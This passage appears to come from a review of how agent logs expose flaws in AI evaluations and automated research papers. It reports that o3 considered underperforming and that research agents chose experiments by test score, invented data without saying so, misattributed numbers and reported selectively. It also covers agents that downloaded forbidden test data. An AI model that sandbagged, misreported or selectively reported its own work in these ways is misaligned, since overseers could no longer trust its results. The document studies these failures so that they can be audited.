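One of the three objections Kirgis and colleagues respond to is that developers should build better benchmarks, which would make log reading unnecessary. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. τ-Bench partly supports the objection, since a cleaned version now exists and future users won't need to rediscover its faults. But the researchers found those faults by reading logs, and a grader that checks only answers, however much improved, would not reveal that o3 had considered underperforming.

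Another objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world, so an unexpected shortcut that works is a kind of ability, and evaluators could test for dangerous conduct separately. One reply is that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a leaked answer won't carry over to a task without one. The objection is stronger when the result is easy to check and the agent can't affect anything else. A person who needs a mathematical proof and has a program to verify it can ignore how the agent found it. Separate safety tests are useful, but evaluators must first know what to test for, and reading logs is one way to find out.

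The third objection is that log reading only moves the problem to the language models that read long logs, which are expensive and make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on additional runs. Whether these models are accurate enough depends on what the evaluator wants to prove.

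### Finding a case and estimating a rate

An evaluator looking for something rare and serious, such as an agent deleting a database, may need only one confirmed case. People can easily check a flagged transcript, so false alarms waste some time, while a missed case could leave a dangerous agent in use. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise designing such a search to miss as few cases as possible. When the goal is to estimate how often something happens, both kinds of error can distort the result.

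Suppose that an agent deletes a database in 10 of 10,000 runs. An automated reader catches 90% of the deletions and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It will flag about 109 runs, 9 of which contain a deletion. This works well for finding deletions, since people can read 109 transcripts and confirm the nine. But the share of runs flagged, 1.09%, is a poor estimate of how often deletions happen, because it is about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

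An evaluator who knows the reader's error rates can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
= (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%.

But if the evaluator believes the false-alarm rate is 0.5% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.66%, still more than six times too high. Estimated rates of rare behavior are therefore unreliable unless people have confirmed the flagged cases.

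Showing that something never happened is even harder. If a perfect reader finds no deletions in 1,000 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the reader catches only half the deletions, that limit doubles to about 0.6%. If nobody has measured what share the reader catches, the evaluator can't set a limit from finding none.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people also check a sample of the transcripts that the reader didn't flag. A random sample won't help much when the event is rare. In the example, the reader missed one deletion among about 9,900 unflagged runs, so someone who read 100 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader search first. For instance, to find agents that cheat by looking up answers, the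 reader could flag every run that used the internet, and people could then review those runs.

### How often automated readers are wrong

Published error rates vary widely with the task. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that people confirmed, and recall is the share of real cases that the reader flagged. The first two rows come from Kirgis and colleagues, and the others come from Kapoor and colleagues.

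| What the reader looked for | Reader | Precision | Recall | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty τ-Bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 92% | 50 tasks |
| Faulty τ-Bench tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 96% | 50 tasks |
| Violated instructions on AssistantBench | GPT-5 | 87% | Not measured | 49 flagged runs |
| Wrong details in the agent's final action on τ-Bench | GPT-5 | 94% | Not measured | 36 flagged runs |
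| Checks by the agent of its own results on CORE-Bench | GPT-5 | 100% | Not measured | 31 flagged runs |

Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision because confirming a flag is much easier than searching long transcripts for missed cases. Their readers are suitable for finding examples, but the counts could be far too low.

On τ-Bench, the readers missed little but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, but human checkers judged 12 of them sound. Requiring a second model to agree would have removed only some of these false alarms, because both models flagged 29 tasks, of which at least six were sound. The human labels are also open to dispute, since Amazon's team disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks. The human checks came after the models had produced a first list, which may have influenced the checkers. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters unaware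 of the automated labels.

Dubois and colleagues report a much better result for detecting refusals on security tasks, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.998 on 400 runs. They don't make clear whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 read the runs, and a researcher supplied the correct labels. Recognizing a refusal also takes less interpretation than deciding whether an airline's policy permits a refund, although a simple search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" had missed some refusals.

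Automated readers also make characteristic mistakes. Some continue the agent's task instead of grading it, and some report content that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the reader cite the relevant passage so that people can check its claims quickly. NIST found that its readers identified shortcuts more reliably when given the intended solution for comparison. It has several models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and in one set of results it counted only cases with an average rating of at least 5. An evaluator searching for rare incidents could lower that threshold and accept more false alarms.

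None of these error rates covers misconduct that an agent considered and then dropped. A reader can misjudge such cases if the developer, to save money, has it stop at the first sign of the behavior. It would stop when o3 considered underperforming and never reach the honest answer. Dubois and colleagues faced a similar problem with agents that first refused a task and then completed it, so they had the reader examine whole transcripts. But language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts, and it is not yet known how quickly readers become less reliable as transcripts grow.

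## Automated research papers checked against their experiment logs

An agent that writes a research paper also chooses which of its experiments to report. New research has no official answer to check the agent's against, as a benchmark does, so a reviewer who sees only the paper depends on the agent's account of its own work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked such accounts against the agents' code and logs. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine learning project from a task description to a finished paper without human help.

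### A tree of experiments behind one paper

The AI Scientist-v2, built by Sakana AI, runs a tree search like the one Koh and colleagues built for websites, except that each node is an experiment. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of work, each with its own tree. The system gets a basic version running, tunes its settings, carries out the main research plan, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.

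1. A language model writes a plan for an experiment and the code to run it.
2. The system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a fault such as a missing legend also makes the node buggy.
3. The system picks several nodes to extend. With a set probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model chooses a promising working node from its scores, training behavior and plots, and the system tries to improve on it.
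4. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next tree.

The default limits add up to 57 nodes, and the system bases its paper on the selected experiments. Every node keeps its plan, code, error message, running time, scores, plots and comments from the models, so the abandoned branches remain available. The fields Yamada and colleagues list describe what each experiment did, but not why the evaluator preferred another.

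Even a complete search tree covers only one run, so auditing it would not reveal other runs whose results were discarded. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. People had chosen three ideas from about forty that the system proposed, run the system several times on each, and picked the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues disclose this selection because they were testing whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

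When Yamada and colleagues examined the code behind the accepted paper, they also found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. According to their summary, the workshop reviewers mainly criticized the paper's reasoning and the narrow range of its tests. The team withdrew the paper after the review, as agreed beforehand.

Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from a person's research idea and keeps a pool of programs instead of a tree. The system edits or rewrites one of its best programs and runs the result. A language model then scores the new program from 0 to 1 for how well its code and output fit the research plan. A high-scoring program replaces the weakest one in the pool. The replaced program is an abandoned branch, and an auditor can recover it only if the log has a copy.

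### A task that no model had seen

Luo and colleagues invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, instead of using a well-known dataset that a model might remember from training. A system might also choose a familiar dataset because it was popular, which would be hard to distinguish from choosing it because it was easy. Each example in the invented task is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the row is accepted. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples. Because the researchers set the rule, the difficulty and any errors in the data, they knew what a sound result should look like.

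In one test, researchers offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names, in random order, and asked each system to evaluate its method on four of them. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets more often when the prompt included the best previous scores, which are higher on those datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47.1% of its choices with the scores and 18.0% without them.

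In another test, the systems had two equally valid measures of accuracy to report. With the measures in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, but it usually reported both when the researchers reversed the order. Readers of its papers couldn't have ruled out that it was picking the more flattering number, but its logs showed that it chose what to report while planning, before it had any results.

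### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and use the test set once at the end. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score will be partly luck, for the same reason that the best of twenty attempts can pass a check by chance.

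In both systems, the model that chooses between experiments can see the test scores. Luo and colleagues tested whether those scores influence its choice.

1. They collected 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from the log of each. Candidate 1 had the best training, validation and test scores, candidate 2 the second best, and so on.
2. They made a second version of each set with the test scores inverted, so that candidate 1 had the worst test score and candidate 5 the best. The training and validation scores stayed the same.
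3. They had each system's own evaluator choose from both versions, ten times per project, which gave 200 trials per condition.

An evaluator that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both conditions. The table shows how often each system chose each candidate.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores inverted |
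|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems. The effect was larger in The AI Scientist v2, which chose the worst candidate about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. This may be because its evaluator compares all five candidates side by side, which makes the highest test score stand out, while Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately.

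The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates results in an ordinary paper, where a candidate would rarely do worst on training and validation but best on the test set. With the original scores, all three measures favored the same candidate. The 200 trials also come from only 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than trials from 200 separate projects would be.

The AI Scientist v2 repeats its winning experiments with different random seeds, which control the randomness in training. This protects against a winner that had a lucky seed, but not against one that happened to suit the test set, if every repeat uses the same test set. To find that problem, a reviewer would need the scores of the losing experiments and a record of the information the evaluator was given when it chose the winner.

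### Datasets that the papers didn't mention

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained on test data. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A score well above that would mean that the program had access to the test labels, or that the system had tested it on other data.

Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But five runs of The AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling, three of them at 100%. The system often used only part of the data it was given, or made up its own dataset, and the papers didn't always disclose this.

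Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper mentioned it. One run used a subset of the data and scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%, a gap that could easily be chance. The other used invented data and scored 66%, which was below the ceiling and so gave no reason for suspicion. In that run the agent abandoned the experiment the user had asked for, and it explained in the log that the invented data would make training or prototyping faster.

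### Reading the paper with and without its logs

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help an auditor. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each project twice, first with the task description, the paper and a set of rules for detecting the fault, then with the logs and code as well. Each table cell gives the result without the logs and code, followed by the result with them.

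| Fault | Correct judgments | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misusing measures of accuracy | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Reporting selectively by test score | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

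With the paper alone, the reader did about as well as random guessing. The row on selective reporting is the most relevant to abandoned branches, because the reader received every configuration the system had tried, with its logs. With this material, the reader found about twice as many cases, while false alarms rose by only two points.

The reader received the logs and the code together, so the table doesn't show how much either would help alone. Code may matter most for detecting training on test data, and logs for detecting selective reporting, but a venue deciding what to request would want separate figures.

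Some of the faults were also artificial. Training on test data hadn't occurred naturally, so the researchers changed the code to mix the training and test sets and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, the reader couldn't have found this fault from the paper alone, and the large improvement in that row came from the test's design.

The instructions for detecting selective reporting were narrow. The reader was to look for a test score well above the training and validation scores, a gap that the paper did not explain. An agent that picked the luckiest of twenty similar experiments might leave no such gap. The printed instructions also end with a question about "data leakage", apparently copied by mistake from the prompt for another fault. If the reader received that wording, that may have caused it to miss some cases.

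All the results come from one model, which still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submitted papers report selectively. With the logs and code, the model would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so only about one flag in five would be correct. With the paper alone, one flag in eight would be correct. A venue could use such a model to decide which papers people should examine, but not to reject papers.

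### Later tests on newer systems

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test, though not a replication. Its research agent saves a checkpoint of every action, and separate audit agents can search these records. The researchers took 50 claims from the agent's final report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. The model's F1 score was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone. This result isn't directly comparable with the 74%, because finding a number that contradicts the record is easier than judging whether a choice of experiments was fair.

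Audits of two other systems' records were less accurate. In one case, the researchers had deleted a coding agent's warning that it had used the same validation set to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In another, they had raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the true value was in another file that the summary referred to. The comparison favors a format that the researchers designed, but the missed cases still show why an auditor can fail with all the evidence available.

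Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in an agent's paper. Four had the paper and code, and only 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. This suggests that code alone is little help when time is short. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the audit agent, and the groups were very small.

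The records also helped the team recover from a real fault, in which the research agent downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. An audit agent found the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, tightened the controls and reran the research from round 6. With only the finished paper, they would have had to discard or repeat the whole project.

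*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of selective reporting by newer agents. In a study called InnovationEval, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed little or nothing about the selection. The agents' transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this. Once the researchers removed the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

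### Which run produced the number

In their own study, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined a simpler failure, in which a paper attributes a real number to the wrong experiment. They used the files from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to recent scientific papers. No agent in the benchmark met the standard set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and a language model judged that only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity check.

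The researchers labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. An auditor has to know which branch produced each result, so a log needs an identifier that links each result to its branch.

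Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks whether the text around a number matches its source. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of the numbers it examined, and people judged most of the rest to be traceable too. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further rather than evidence of misconduct. The researchers also had a second judge grade 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many as the first, so the figure of 21 out of 135 depends heavily on the judge.

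An agent's judgment of a branch can also be wrong. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored existing runs from their logs, including attempts to train a small language model faster. In those attempts, only 16% of the experiments that agents judged to be improvements beat the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. On a set of hardware design tasks, agents also made the opposite mistake, as 20% of the experiments they judged not to be improvements actually were. A log that records each branch's status should therefore include both the measured result and the agent's judgment of it.

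*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnoses failures on 100 research tasks, found that agents sometimes correctly identified problems when they reviewed their own work but left the report unchanged. The software did not require them to fix the problems. A reviewer could find these problems with little effort by searching the log for the agent's self-reviews and comparing them with the report.

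An operator who runs an agent many times should do such checks before choosing which run to use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, across repeated runs of coding agents, runs that broke the rules were disproportionately common among the highest scores, so choosing the highest-scoring run would tend to select one that broke the rules. An automated reader can also check for violations while the research is under way. *RIDAR* (2026) gives the reader the trajectory a few steps at a time and has it report each violation as soon as it can establish it, before later experiments build on it.

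### Proposals to require logs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper that an AI scientist system produces, and that they audit them. No venue appears to have adopted this yet. The rules announced in 2026 concern disclosure and authorship. According to the commentary *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), the computing society ACM requires authors to disclose AI use in the research itself, such as in coding or analysis, but no longer in the writing. NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, requires position papers to be substantially human-written. A disclosure lets a reviewer know that an agent ran the experiments, but not how many it ran or which it left out.

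A rule requiring only the log of the submitted paper would not reveal selection between runs. For the workshop paper, the venue would have needed the logs of every run on the same idea, or at least the number of runs and their results.

Reviewers would also need help with the volume of logs. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent working on mathematical theorems kept a registry of its approaches and their status. The registry, saved messages and tool calls together made it possible to reconstruct why the agent had abandoned some approaches, but working out which approaches had advanced, failed or been dropped took substantial review. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes organizing the record around artifacts, the items the agent produces. A reviewer could then see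 which earlier artifacts led to each one, what evidence supports each claim, and which branch changed the course of the research.

Linking a paper's claims to sources, code and experiments makes errors easier to find but doesn't eliminate them. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited a system that makes these links and still found unresolved mismatches at rates of 3.6% to 16.7%. The three systems they compared it with had higher rates.

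A venue would also have to trust that the logs were genuine. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the faults they planted, and a dishonest submitter could likewise edit logs to hide a fault.

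## Data analyses that were tried and not reported

An agent that analyzes existing data also has to choose what to report, because a dataset and a question rarely determine a single analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams made different but reasonable decisions in their analyses, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not.

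*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes each decision in a data analysis as a fork, and each route through the forks as an analysis path that may lead to a different result. If analysts choose their path after seeing the data, the result they report partly reflects that choice.

### Three choices, 36 analyses

Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether immigration affects public support for welfare, and has three choices to make.

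| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Support for public health care, pensions, jobs or housing | 4 |
| Measure of immigration | Foreign-born share of the population, yearly inflow, or change over ten years | 3 |
| Adjustments | None, age and income, or age, income and country | 3 |

These give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 analyses, and a fourth choice with three options would make 108. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If immigration has no effect, each analysis still has a 5% chance of looking significant. As with an agent's repeated attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false success grows with the number of analyses, and it reaches 84% for 36 independent ones. Because these analyses share data, the real chance would be lower,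 but usually still well above 5%.

An analyst can introduce the same bias while running only one test. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, Gelman (2018) imagines a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not women, and tests only the men. If there is no real effect in either group and the researcher always tests the group with the stronger pattern, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly twice the stated 5%, even though the researcher can truthfully report making only one comparison. The psychologist Mark Rubin gives a subtler example, in which a researcher sees that self-esteem scores are skewed and takes their logarithm before testing for a gender difference. The transformation is good practice, but choosing it based on the data also raises the risk of a false positive.

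### Opposing conclusions from the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's stated beliefs affect which path it takes. They wrote two personas with opposing beliefs for each of four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For the immigration question, one persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and the other wanted much looser ones. Both had instructions to analyze the data rigorously, and neither was told to reach a particular result.

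Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, logged the code, results and reasons, and used everything so far to plan the next round. At the end it picked one of its 100 models to report. The 20 agents per persona produced 160 reports in total. Another agent repaired any faulty statistical tests, and GPT-5.4 then checked for major errors. Miao and colleagues used only the 137 reports that passed this check.

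On immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with 42 human teams whose views were known. Each team estimated how much welfare support changes for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, and the pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 2.8 percentage points higher than those of the anti-immigration teams. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link to welfare attitudes, the agents' choices alone still produced a gap of 0.8 points.

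In the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly the same average results in the first round. The gap between them grew over the next nine rounds, as the agents explored different kinds of models, and widened again when each agent picked its final model. In one pair of runs, both agents found a small negative effect in a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent planned further adjustments because it suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result. A human analyst could reasonably have responded either way.

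Pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure immigration by yearly flows, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the total stock of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. Reviewers were unlikely to notice this because they saw a summary of only one model out of the 100. At least two of three human experts found no major error in 31 of 40 sampled reports. But the experts agreed only weakly, so passing their review is modest evidence that an analysis is sound.

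### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose a number that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines different data. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

Here t₀ is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a set of defensible ones. Suppose the set contains 1,000 analyses and 20 of them give a result at least as high as t₀. The smaller tail is then 2%, and doubling it gives m = 0.04. The doubling allows for results extreme in either direction, as in a two-sided test.

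Nobody has a full list of defensible analyses, so the researchers estimate the m-value with a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap.

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents per persona analyze the data and log every model they fit, including those they don't report.
3. Other agents review the logged models and remove any with major errors.
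4. The evaluator finds where the reported result falls among the remaining models and calculates m.
5. To find the margin of error, the evaluator resamples whole runs instead of single models, because models from one run resemble each other.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed review. The set cost about $100, and an evaluator can use it to check any number of claims on the same question. Miao and colleagues compared results by their Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A result is significant if its Z-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. The middle 95% of Z-statistics from the agents' models ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide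 as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the usual margin of error left out most of the uncertainty.

### What 13.5% in the extreme 5% means

The 42 human teams had reported 897 analyses. If these were random draws from the agents' set, about 45 would fall in its most extreme 5%, but about 121 (13.5%) did. Of the statistically significant human analyses, 40% were in the extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant models. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

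It is also consistent with other explanations. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried, and a different method can give an extreme result without anyone having selected it. The agents' models had also passed a review for major errors, while the human analyses only had to come from a team with a known view and have a usable Z-statistic. A team that mistakenly underestimated its standard errors would get a very large Z. One anti-immigration analysis had a Z of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, which could have been selected from many attempts or caused by a single error in a formula. Because each team contributed about 21 analyses on average, a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

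An extreme result may even be the correct one. If most analysts overlook an important adjustment, the analysis that includes it will give a different result from the rest. The 13.5% figure shows that the human analyses weren't typical of the agents' set, but explaining why would require records of what each team tried.

### Five thousand runs with fewer instructions

Bertran and colleagues gave their agents more freedom. They specified the quantity to estimate but let the agents decide how to clean the data, what to adjust for, and how many statistical models to try. They used three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI coding tools, and US election surveys. Four AI models worked under five personas, which ranged from a skeptic to an analyst told to find support for the hypothesis by any means and to leave that instruction out of the report.

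Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full transcript of each run, because in pilot runs some agents had invented their results or recalled published findings instead of analyzing the data. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Even among these, agents disagreed about the size and sometimes the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher for the most determined persona than for the most skeptical one, depending on the dataset. The audit removed 57% of the most determined persona's runs and 23% of the neutral runs, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

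The two studies differ on how much a belief matters by itself. In Bertran and colleagues' runs, agents that expected the hypothesis to be true supported it only slightly more often than agents that expected it to be false. Large shifts appeared only when the prompt told the agent to look for support. Miao and colleagues found clear gaps from beliefs alone, even when they specified in advance which quantity to estimate. But their agents had to fit 100 models and were reminded before each round to "recall your perspective on this research question". A stated belief may have little effect on an agent that fits a few models and much more on one that has to keep searching. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) raises the concern that, in ordinary use, a researcher who mentions an expected result could steer the agent toward it.

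### Finding the forks afterwards

Miao and colleagues gave their agents a list of seven kinds of choice to vary. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) instead found the choices by reading finished analyses. They used 204 of Bertran and colleagues' agent analyses of the soccer data and 19 analyses of the same data by the original human teams.

A language model reads each script and its report and extracts every decision, such as how to handle players with no skin-tone rating. It groups decisions that do the same thing under different names into one option. It then groups options into forks, placing two options at the same fork if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script. Uncertain cases go to a person.

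This produced 317 forks with 777 options, though most forks came up in only a few analyses. Seventeen were both common and contested, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and split between options. How to estimate standard errors was the fork that most influenced whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, and few readers of a report would think to question that choice. The total is approximate, since repeated runs on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks, but the common forks were much more stable.

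Lists that researchers draw up themselves miss many of these forks. Bertran and colleagues had sorted decisions from the same agents into 21 categories, and a third of the decisions fitted none of them. Reports also leave out decisions. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code, and 53% of those in the human teams' code, from the text alone. They estimate that 7% to 9% of decisions appear in the code but not in the report, though this figure roughly doubled when they used a different model as the reader.

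ForkSCOPE works from the script and report that each agent delivered, so the map would usually omit a model that an agent fitted and then removed from the code because of the result. An auditor would need the agent's transcript to find that attempt.

### Analysis that leaves no record

Everyday use may leave no such transcript to check. Ashton (2026) argues in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* that people who analyze data by chatting with an AI model explore many paths and, by default, leave no auditable record. She calls this invisible forking. In one of her invented examples, a health insurer wants to know whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary medical scans.

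| Attempt | Change to the analysis | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple comparison of before and after | 3% | Not significant |
| 2 | Adjusts for age and sex | 5% | 0.08 |
| 3 | Leaves out emergency scans, which the rule doesn't cover | 7% | 0.03 |
| 4 | Keeps only continuously enrolled members | 9% | 0.01 |

The insurer reports the fourth result. The analyst has a sensible reason for every change and believes each one improved the analysis. But the p-value of 0.01 is not adjusted for the other three attempts, or for the likelihood that the analyst would have continued if the fourth had failed.

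Ashton gives three reasons why AI makes this worse. A new attempt takes seconds instead of hours. The model's output doesn't include a count of earlier attempts. And in a conversation, each attempt feels like a refinement of the last rather than a new draw from a range of possible results. Her paper contains no measurements, so it can't show how often this happens.

Her claim about records is also too broad, because coding agents such as Claude Code keep transcripts. It fits better when a person pastes results from a chat window into a report, or when a transcript exists but nobody passes it on. Even when a transcript is saved, someone has to work out that it contains four analyses of one question.

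Ashton proposes that before they start, analysts write down their main analysis, the findings that would make them distrust it, and a promise to disclose every attempt. This would make a log much easier to use, because a reader could compare the reported analysis with the planned one and look for where they diverged.

### The paths an agent tried and the paths it could have tried

A log contains the paths that one agent tried. The agent could have tried many more, which an evaluator can only sample by running more agents. Miao and colleagues built their sample by pooling the logs of 60 runs, so it is easy to confuse the paths an agent could have tried with the paths one agent did try.

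Suppose an agent fits 100 models, all measuring immigration by the total stock, and reports one from the middle of its results. Its log shows no sign of selection, since the reported model is typical of the 100. But stock measures tend to give negative results, so the report may look extreme next to models that use flows. A reviewer can therefore detect selection at the end of a run from that run's log, but can detect a bias in what the agent explored only by comparing the run with others.

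| What happened | What the agent's log can show | What further runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fits 100 models and reports the most favorable | The other 99 models and perhaps the reason for the choice | Whether the reported result is unusual |
| The agent explores only models that tend to favor one side | The models, but not that they are one-sided | That other agents get different results |
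| The agent looks at the data, then runs one analysis | One analysis, and the earlier look if the log includes it | Whether other reasonable analyses disagree, but not why the agent chose this one |
| The agent follows a plan made before it saw the data | The plan and its date | A low m-value if the plan was unusual, although nobody selected the result |
| A user runs ten agents and keeps one report | Nothing about the other nine runs | Whether the reported result is unusual |
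| All agents make the same mistake | The mistake, if a reader recognizes it | Nothing, because the result looks typical |

The third row is the case that Gelman and Loken had in mind. An agent that reports its first analysis can still be biased, because it may have chosen its method based on a chart or a table of averages. The m-value can't show whether this happened, because it keeps the data fixed, and the bias depends on what the agent would have done with different data. An evaluator could test for it by shuffling the outcomes, rerunning the same agent several times and checking whether it still chose the same group, measure and adjustments.

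The user's prompt or the AI model's tendencies can also bias a first analysis, even before the agent looks at the data. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the two sides had nearly the same average in the first round, so reporting an early model would have removed most of the gap between them. The early models weren't necessarily right, though, because both sides used the same underlying AI model and may have shared its tendency to choose simple methods.

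An agent's statements about its own choices are also weak evidence. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding, but warns that this doesn't establish that Claude models resist letting the data guide their choices. In the same paper, agents reanalyzed data from a well-known employment study by the economists Card and Krueger. The agents' reported p-values clustered just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched through alternatives to the original analysis, including other measures of employment. Two recent models judged up to 99.5% of the analyses to be sound. The cluster appears only across many runs, so a reader of one log might just see an agent try a few sensible alternatives.

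### Whether the sample represents the defensible analyses

An m-value is only as reliable as the set of analyses it is calculated from. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of how people use records of alternative analyses, notes that there is no single correct set. Miao and colleagues say that their results depend on the agents, personas and prompts, and that anyone who reports an m-value should also report how they produced it.

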